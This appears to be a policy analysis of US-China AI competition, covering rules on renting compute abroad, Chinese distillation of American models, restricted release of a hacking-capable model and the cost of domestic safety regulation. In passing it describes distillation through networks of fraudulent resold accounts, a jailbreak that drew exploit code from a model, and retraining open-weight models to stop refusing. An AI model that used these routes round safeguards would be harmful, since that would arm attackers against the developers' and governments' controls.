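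In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented compute made up more than a third of China's total supply. It now estimates a fifth. Its estimate of the amount of rented compute hardly changed, from about 1 million H100-equivalents in an earlier simulation to 1.2 million, but its estimate of China's other compute grew. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, well above the 1.7 to 3 million worked out earlier from chip locations. A year of growth and the inclusion of chips abroad could explain much of the difference, but the figure is still uncertain.

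ChinaTalk estimates how many months later China's frontier compute would reach a given level with the rule than without it. The model counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented chips. For every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the estimated delay by the end of 2028 is slightly more than one month.

How much the rule will stop depends on how much rented compute it covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how much compute leaks to Chinese companies anyway. Uncertainty about these three factors explains about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the share of rented compute covered, the share of licence applications refused, and the share of compute that does not leak. The inputs below are invented, and the delays assume 1.1 months for every ten percentage points.

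| | Covered by the rule | Licences refused | Not lost to leakage | Rented compute stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 9 months |
| Moderate enforcement | 95% | 80% | 70% | 53% | 6 months |
| Broad exemption, weak enforcement | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 2 months |

According to ChinaTalk, the rule legally covers nearly all the rented frontier compute that outsiders can see, so the poor result in the last row would come mostly from how officials apply it. Those officials have a manageable number of places to watch, because three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants.

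Leakage is harder to judge. Chips and computing power have reached Chinese companies through intermediaries that looked harmless, and American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation involving one buyer of at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations, which should make smuggling harder. But a chip's location does not reveal who is using it remotely, so the rental rule still depends on customer checks.

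Political will may matter more than any of these factors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split. Commerce now has to enforce a rule it did not write, and ChinaTalk doubts that it will do so consistently.

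### Why a delay in compute is a shorter delay in capability

A country that loses chips still benefits from better algorithms, so its effective compute recovers faster than its stock of hardware. If replacing the chips takes many months, the loss sets back its progress by fewer months than that.

The earlier formula for converting compute ratios into months gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the rule stopped all rentals and China lost a third of its frontier compute, the American advantage would be 1.5 times as large. If the leader's effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the extra lead is 12 × ln(1.5) / ln(13), or about 1.9 months.

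ChinaTalk's rate of slightly more than a month for every ten points would mean a compute delay of about 11 months in the same case. One explanation could be that China's frontier compute grows only about 1.6-fold a year, so replacing a lost third takes 11 months. If it instead grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock, an 11-month delay would require rentals to account for two-thirds of China's frontier compute by the end of 2028 in the absence of the rule. Losing those rentals would then add about five months to the American lead.

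There is some evidence for each explanation. SemiAnalysis had predicted that overseas leasing by China's big cloud companies would only double by 2029. But sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026. Either way, stopping every rental would add perhaps two to five months to the American lead, and realistic enforcement would add less.

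These figures still leave out copying, which already keeps the gap in AI models narrower than the gap in compute. A follower that falls further behind also has more to learn from the leader. In Gan's model, where the leader pauses, a follower that lost a third of its research compute would take only about a month longer to catch up than the 12 months it would otherwise need.

The loss of rented compute could also hurt more than the formula suggests. A lab whose remaining chips are scattered across small clusters may be unable to do a large pre-training run at all. The rule also limits how widely a lab can run its models, because the threshold of 760 H100-equivalents is low enough to cover large inference deployments. A Shanghai investor told Hindustan Times that talent might follow the computing power. Later chip purchases can't replace engineers who leave. So a modest delay on benchmarks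 could come with a larger loss in how much AI work China can do.

### What the first weeks can show

Some Chinese developers have already reported trouble. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but Lin cites a Reuters report of 26 November that it was behind schedule. One of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, said that losing all its overseas computing power might lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

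The larger companies also expect delays. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all thought to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. Smaller labs are less able to withstand delays because they make no profit and need new models to attract investors.

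The reports about Zhipu are weak evidence that the rule had an effect. GLM-5.5 was due the same month the rule began, and existing providers can keep serving Chinese customers until February. The model may have been late for other reasons, such as technical problems. The reports about Zhipu and Moonshot also come from anonymous sources, and the one about Moonshot is a forecast of what would happen if it lost all its rented computing. Some customers did lose capacity even before the rule, however. ChinaTalk notes that Oracle dropped a deal with Tencent in early November after American officials raised concerns. The deal would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years.

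American companies also began to act against distillation at about the same time, so the effects of the two measures are hard to separate. Kyle Chan expects the measures against distillation to slow the post-training behind smaller updates, and the loss of remote computing to mostly delay the large pre-training runs that produce a new flagship model. If he is right, flagship delays in the second half of 2027 would be better evidence that the rental rule is working than late updates this winter would be.

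Developers also differ in how exposed they are to the rule. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other developers. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. If the rule is slowing developers down, Moonshot should fall behind more than DeepSeek. If both fall behind equally, the cause is more likely something they share, such as less access to American models.

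### Do controls make China self-sufficient sooner?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, which then have the money and customers to improve. Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Huawei took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, and companies such as Tencent are likely to spend much more on Chinese chips in 2027. According to Hindustan Times, the bank UBS thinks domestic chipmakers' share could reach almost 90% in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

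A higher market share for Chinese chipmakers does not necessarily mean more compute for China, so judging whether controls have backfired requires looking at total supply. Suppose China gets 100 units of chips a year, 40 of them domestic. If foreign supply falls from 60 units to 5 and domestic output rises to only 45, the domestic share reaches 90%, but China gets half as many chips as before.

Chinese chipmakers are still short of memory and manufacturing tools, and money alone won't fix that quickly. CXMT has started to produce HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works. Even Xiang Ligang, an expert quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. This is a reason to think controls on chipmaking machines matter more in the long run than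 controls on chips. A ban on machines makes it harder for Chinese firms to meet the demand for domestic chips that a chip ban creates.

China's decision to block the H200 also weakens the objection. The government wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips even when American ones were available, so selling more to China would not have ended its drive for self-sufficiency. More sales might have slowed that drive by giving companies less reason to put up with worse domestic chips, but the government seems ready to stop them from buying American chips.

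The objection is more convincing for inference than for training. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Global Times that chips from Huawei and from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, can already handle many inference tasks. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, thinks a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Once Chinese firms have rewritten their software for those chips, they have less reason to return to Nvidia if the United States relaxes its rules.

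Chan expects the controls to widen the gap between American and Chinese models in the near term but make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether China's domestic systems can sustain long training runs. So the controls help the United States more if the next two or three years are decisive than if the contest lasts for decades.

### Lost sales, third countries and retaliation

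American firms lose business under the controls. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a House disclosure that ChinaTalk cites, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. At the same rough price of $25,000 each, the sites would have cost about $28 billion, much of it for chips. Lower sales could also leave American chipmakers with less money for research.

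This loss is smaller while chips are scarce, because a supplier can sell to someone else what it would have sold to China. The terms for H200 exports are designed for such scarcity, since exporters must show that American buyers will not have to wait. If production catches up with demand, each refused sale will cost American companies more. The controls may also shift business between American firms. A cloud company headquartered in America can still get chips into Malaysia without the new licence, while a local competitor must apply for one.

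That advantage is one source of friction with third countries. A government in Southeast Asia might reasonably see a rule against diversion to China as a way of handing its market to American cloud companies. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status under American export law. Holland & Knight note that the rule also restricts some close American partners. Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot get the automatic authorisation open to designers in more favoured countries, and will face immediate disruption unless they already have individual approval.

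CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that, under the framework, countries in the middle group might build a modest AI industry of their own that reduced their dependence on both Washington and China, instead of moving closer to either. The November rule carries less of this risk because it caps no country's total and names only five for special treatment. Under the rule, a Malaysian data centre can buy American chips with a licence and rent them to customers from most of the world.

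The rule is still costly for a small state that hosts data centres, because Chinese customers had reserved capacity for years ahead, and a data centre owner who loses them must quickly find others to pay for the building. The host government can improve its chances of getting licences by showing that it knows who uses its chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced, just before the rule came out, that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

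China could retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials, as it did after earlier chip controls. That would hurt chipmakers in countries that had no part in writing the American rule. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry said that it firmly opposed the rule and that the United States was disrupting global supply chains. But Beijing may have less reason to escalate over rented chips, because losing them also pushes Chinese companies towards the domestic suppliers the government wants them to use.

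Chinese labs may respond on their own, whatever Beijing does. ChinaTalk asks whether losing rented compute will make them try harder to steal model weights or learn American labs' methods. A copied model is most useful to a lab that no longer has the compute to train its own, so tighter chip controls make it more important for American developers to guard their models.

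## Can a state control who gets to use or copy its models?

A state can decide who may open an account to use its developers' best models, and it can require those developers to protect the models' weights. These limits can delay a rival for months but are unlikely to keep a capability from it permanently, because a rival without access can still train on the models' outputs, read published research and build something similar later.

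A capability can reach a rival that never matched the leader's buildup in five ways:

| Route | What the rival gets | What a state or developer can restrict | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Answers and finished work | Accounts, and the tasks a model will do | Resold accounts |
| Distillation | Training material | Suspicious accounts, and how much reasoning users see | New accounts under false names |
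| Stolen weights | The whole model | Who can reach the files, and their export | Insiders and hackers |
| Published methods | The recipe | What companies publish | Staff who change jobs, and independent rediscovery |
| Open-weight release | The whole model, legally | Releases by domestic developers | Releases by foreign developers, and copies already downloaded |

Users can get around a developer's limits on who may use its models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But proxy services buy accounts elsewhere and resell the access, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A developer can also limit what a model can be used for, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by adding *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block such requests.

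A rival that steals a model's weights can run the model without doing its own research, provided it has the chips. It also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Export law probably covers weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reasons that giving a foreigner access to them is a release of technology, for which the government can require a licence. But licence rules don't stop thieves, so protection depends mostly on the developer's own security, such as limiting which employees and machines can reach the files. Tight security can slow down researchers who need those files.

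Published methods are harder still to contain, because rivals can often work out what a company keeps to itself, as AlphaFold 2's imitators did.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The developer writes many prompts in an area where the student is weak, collects the teacher's answers, and trains the student to answer the same way. These answers are better than any the student could have produced, and the developer avoids much of the cost of creating worked examples. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

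The teacher can do more than supply answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces the scores that reinforcement learning needs. It says DeepSeek also had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This reasoning shows the student how to reach the answer. A distiller can also use the teacher to generate tens of thousands of new practice problems.

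A student model learns only what the prompts cover, so distillation rarely copies all of a model's capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged this in an April 2026 memo accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models. He wrote that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

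Blocking distillation is difficult because each request can look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers spread the requests out to hide this pattern. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect the pattern, tightened identity checks on the account types that resellers most often abused, and begun sharing warning signs with other companies. It is also trying to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. Stricter versions of any of these measures would catch more distillers but also inconvenience more paying customers.

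### What the accusations rest on

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek that month, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

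Kratsios's memo of 23 April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities mainly in China. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack yet known. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation efforts by several developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. According to Lin, OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract reasoning that it hides from users, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

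China's government calls the accusations unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Moonshot told Chinese media that changes to the architecture of its Kimi K3 model, not distillation, had improved it. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

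The public evidence is better on who used Claude than on how much they gained. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax is the most detailed case because Anthropic caught it before it released the model it was training. Within 24 hours of Anthropic launching a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

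But Anthropic did not publish the records behind this evidence, so outsiders cannot check it, and it used the findings to argue for tighter chip controls on its competitors. The accusation and Moonshot's denial may both be true, since a developer could collect millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to a better architecture. The estimate that distillation halves the American lead needs separate evidence, because the number of exchanges does not show how many months they saved.

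The American response so far has been mainly to share information. Kratsios's memo committed the government to this and to coordinating companies' defences. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of the entities responsible and allow sanctions against them. Sanctions might deter a company that wants Western customers, but they would do less to deter a reseller that can reopen under another name.

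### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also choose who gets a dangerous capability first. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that it could find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in systems thought to be highly secure. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and agencies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

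The best public result comes from the web browser Firefox. Anthropic reported in May that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. Firefox is one well-staffed project, and bugs differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but the result suggests that a head start of a few weeks can be useful.

The strictest phase was short, ending on 9 June when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, less than three months after it had judged existing safeguards insufficient for a model of this kind, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 has classifiers that block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic set the classifiers to refuse many requests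 that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error.

OpenAI also limited public access to its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, according to a letter from US senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). OpenAI had complained that the government reviews of its model were not sustainable.

Restricted release can help attackers as well as defenders. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The Chinese government has voiced concern that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon against China. If a leading state shares such a model only with selected partners, a rival may suspect that it is preparing an attack, which gives the rival another reason to build its own model.

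### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. The order came after Amazon researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

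Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that section before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The other power lets the department require a licence when goods might go to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

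It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code, and officials wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The department could reply that distillation turns access into release, since enough answers can be used to reproduce part of the model. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

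The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June, it restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised to let the government test major new models and their safeguards before release. In his 26 June letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had reserved the right to change the restrictions again.

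The order seems to have kept nothing from a rival such as a Chinese state hacker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the administration believed the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. In *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Swift (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later called the order a step towards common standards for reviewing frontier models. Kessler also told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

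### What the shutdown cost users and allies

Customers lost the two models for 18 days, although Anthropic's other models kept working. Nobody seems to have quantified the loss. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Now that the models are back, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases, since it thinks no model can be completely jailbreak-proof.

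The order hurt the people whom restricted release was supposed to help. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had negotiated access to Mythos 5 just days before. More than 80 cybersecurity experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading figures considered the order self-defeating because it pushed allies away and weakened shared defences.

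European politicians concluded that they could not rely on American models. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure that they control. The shutdown strengthened the argument for a plan the European Commission had already proposed on 3 June, to triple the Union's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Even this would leave Europe far behind, because the world's stock of AI compute has been tripling about every 11 months. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, thinks Europe should instead build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances with like-minded countries.

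An ally that wants insurance against another shutdown can use Chinese models, which is faster than building its own. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. A state that often uses access controls may therefore lose customers to the rival it was trying to hold back.

### How long a restriction lasts, and what spreads afterwards

Access controls on a new capability can work only until about the time it reaches models that anyone can download. Chinese developers release many of the strongest open-weight models, so their lag is a reasonable guide to how long that takes. Epoch AI estimates the lag at seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. At that pace, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in about November 2026, or anywhere from August 2026 to June 2027. This is only a rough guide to hacking skill, because Epoch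 AI's index measures general capability. The German Marshall Fund thought Chinese models were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

A developer cannot undo an open-weight release. A company that hosts its own model can ban a user or add a classifier overnight, as Anthropic did in June. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do neither, and anyone with modest skills can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The leading state can forbid its own developers to release weights, but not foreign ones. Anthropic sees signs that Chinese labs have started to keep their best models private. If so, this would slow the spread of the newest Chinese capabilities to criminals and small states, but not to the Chinese government.

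The models that spread also tend to have weaker safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, but an independent assessment published in April 2026 found a similar problem in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic cites both results to support its own policy, and notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

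Distillation may widen the difference, because a developer that trains on a teacher model's best coding answers has little reason to copy its refusals. But for a capable open-weight model, the original safeguards matter less than these percentages suggest, since a determined user can remove even good ones.

### Restricting a capability or preparing for it

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading should not be the main strategy. The cost of reproducing a given capability keeps falling, so a government trying to contain it would have to monitor more and more people, with increasingly intrusive methods. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and she wants governments to build defences before that period ends.

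Anthropic, which wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, puts more weight on restriction. It argues that if a hostile government had been the first to have a model as capable as Mythos, it could have used the model to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. Toner's argument is strongest for criminals and small groups, who get a capability when it becomes cheap, while Anthropic's is strongest for a well-funded rival state, which may be only months behind.

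The two approaches depend on each other, because the number of flaws defenders can repair is their monthly repair rate multiplied by the months of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that important software has 10,000 serious flaws and defenders repair 1,500 a month. If a rival gets a comparable model after four months, 4,000 flaws remain. Defenders could repair them all with three more months of delay, or by doubling their repair rate over the original four months. An 18-day halt in repairs would leave about 900 more flaws open, so a restriction that cuts off defenders can make them lose part of the time it was supposed to gain.

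Real defences are slower than this example because hospitals and power companies often take a long time to install a software patch after it is written. Even less can be done in seven months about other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Better defences against those require vaccines, stockpiles and ways to detect outbreaks, which usually take years to develop. Restriction is worth more for biological capabilities than for hacking, provided governments start on those defences before the capability appears.

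## Do rules on deployment at home cost a state its lead?

A government that worries about dangerous models can also regulate the companies that build and use AI at home. American politicians often object that this would let China take the lead. That seems wrong for current American safety rules, which mostly require a few very rich companies to test their models and report dangers. A rule that stopped development for several months would reduce the American lead much more, and so could many small rules together.

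### Who pays for each kind of rule

Rules that require testing a model and reporting the results before release put that work on its developer. The work costs about the same however many customers the model will have, so a large developer can afford it more easily than a small one.

Limits on particular uses mainly affect the organisations that use AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the Colorado AI Act of 2024 as an example. As passed, the act required institutions that make decisions with AI to check every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Such a rule has little effect on training, but it may deter hospitals and small businesses from using AI at all, and developers would then lose customers.

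Liability rules make a company pay after something goes wrong. A 1% chance of a $10 billion judgment is an expected cost of $100 million. A large developer could afford that, but a startup might not survive losing the case, so it may decide not to release its model. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that uncertain liability paralyses companies and that clear rules let them plan.

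Limits on training include caps on compute, licences for large runs and compulsory pauses. They directly affect how fast capability grows, so they can reduce a state's lead faster than the other kinds of rule.

Any of these rules can slow a country by taking up staff and compute, delaying releases, or reducing the revenue that pays for more compute. Lost revenue takes the longest to have an effect. A developer that sells less has less money for chips, and investors become less willing to supply the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic are particularly exposed because both are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at trillion-dollar valuations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Google and Meta can pay for chips with advertising revenue, so a bad year for AI sales would affect their compute less.

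### A testing duty compared with a three-month delay

Alexander estimates the cost of testing from the budgets of two nonprofits that already test models for dangerous abilities, METR (about $5 million a year) and Apollo Research (about $15 million). He arrives at $25 million after allowing for higher salaries at a large company. He puts the cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times his estimate, or about 1% of training costs.

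The table uses the low end of his range for training and adds a release delay for a hypothetical developer. The developer earns $5 billion a month, a new model would raise that by 20%, and half of the extra revenue is profit, so a three-month delay costs it $1.5 billion. It has 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and each costs $25,000, as before. The last column converts the lost compute into time, assuming that effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

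| | Cost | Share of a $25 billion training run | Compute the money would buy | Lead lost through buying less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | $25 million | 0.1% | 1,000 H100-equivalents | A few hours |
| Testing with staff time, paperwork and short delays | $250 million | 1% | 10,000 | About a day |
| Release three months late | $1.5 billion | 6% | 60,000 | About a week |

The delay costs 60 times as much as the tests, so a government that wants to protect its lead should care more about how long a review takes than about how many tests it includes. Even so, the lost profit is equivalent to only about a week of the lead. Whether the developer can keep working during the review matters more. If it can use the finished model internally and keep training the next one, it loses little beyond that week. If the review also holds up the next model, the developer could lose the full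 three months, out of an American lead that averages about seven months.

Alexander's training cost is a guess and may be too high. If the run cost a tenth as much, testing alone would be 1% of the cost, which is still small. The revenue figure depends on whether other companies also have to delay. If only one company delays, its customers can switch to another American model. If every American company has to delay, customers have fewer alternatives, though some may choose a Chinese model that has nearly caught up.

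### The case that safety rules cost little

Alexander thinks the effect of American safety rules is so small compared with the American advantage in compute that nobody can tell whether they help or hurt. He starts from a 10-fold advantage. The current bills would add about 1% to training costs, and he thinks the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. The United States could then train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times. At 13-fold annual growth, that difference equals about three days of growth.

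Alexander compares this with chip policy. He cites an Institute for Progress projection that the United States will add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no chips are smuggled, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. Allowing sales of advanced chips would cut the ratio to about two. He finds it strange that some of the people most worried about safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, also wanted to relax export controls.

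He also gives reasons why safety rules might lengthen the lead. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights, which could push them to guard against Chinese spies as well as escaping AI systems. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. If modest rules prevent an accident, they may also prevent the much harsher rules a frightened government would write after one.

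Abiri reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that giving up safety rules for speed, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers substantially, and reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. He doubts all three. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In his view, if a rival gets the same capabilities within months, a country has accepted permanent risks for a temporary benefit. The risks he describes include cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and, eventually, AI systems that nobody controls.

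A short lead weakens the case for deregulation, but it also makes delay more damaging. A three-month review takes up nearly half of a seven-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year one. The value of the lead depends on how the country uses it. If it repairs its software in that time, it keeps the benefit after the rival catches up.

Abiri's evidence that regulation can speed up innovation comes mostly from other industries and is weaker than he suggests. Firms that completed a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but those firms were probably stronger to begin with. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and had drug companies pay fees that funded more reviewers. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator works faster, but a 9.9-month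 review would still be longer than the American lead in AI.

### The case that rules add up

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Sacks had argued a few weeks earlier that President Biden, in his executive order on AI, hamstrung American companies without considering whether China would do the same. Abiri quotes both, along with OpenAI's 2025 warning that AI development would move to countries with lighter rules. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the European Union's AI Act, arguing that compliance would add overhead to all spending on AI.

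The strongest version of this case is that the costs of many rules add up. Alexander considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might follow. Ten rules that each added 1% to the cost of training would together take about two weeks off the American lead, at 13-fold annual growth. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply the cost by 2.6 and take off about four and a half months. Few people would notice when the total became serious, because each rule would look affordable when it passed.

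Deployment rules could cost the United States its lead without any single legislature intending it, since every state can write its own. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation cited competition with China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

Rules can also entrench large companies. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgage products. Alexander expects laws like Colorado's to have a similar effect, because nervous customers could settle on one big supplier with a good legal team. A country with fewer AI companies may find fewer new uses for its models, even if its best model stays ahead.

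This objection applies more to limits on use than to the duties on frontier developers. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their main duties for the largest developers, so a startup with a small model can ignore most of them. The objection would apply more strongly to these duties if their thresholds stayed fixed while training got cheaper, because more small companies would cross them every year.

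### The rules in Europe, China and the United States

The main regimes differ more in how they are enforced than in what they ask of developers.

| Regime | Main duties for developers | What happens if a company fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
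| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment, file algorithms with the regulator, follow content rules | The regulator can hold up a public launch |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety policy, report serious incidents | Civil penalties, in California up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nothing, since the accord is voluntary |

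The EU has the largest fines. The invented developer above earns $60 billion a year, so it could face a fine of $1.8 billion, more than it would lose from a three-month delay. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than Alexander's estimate of the cost of a year of testing, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to comply. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

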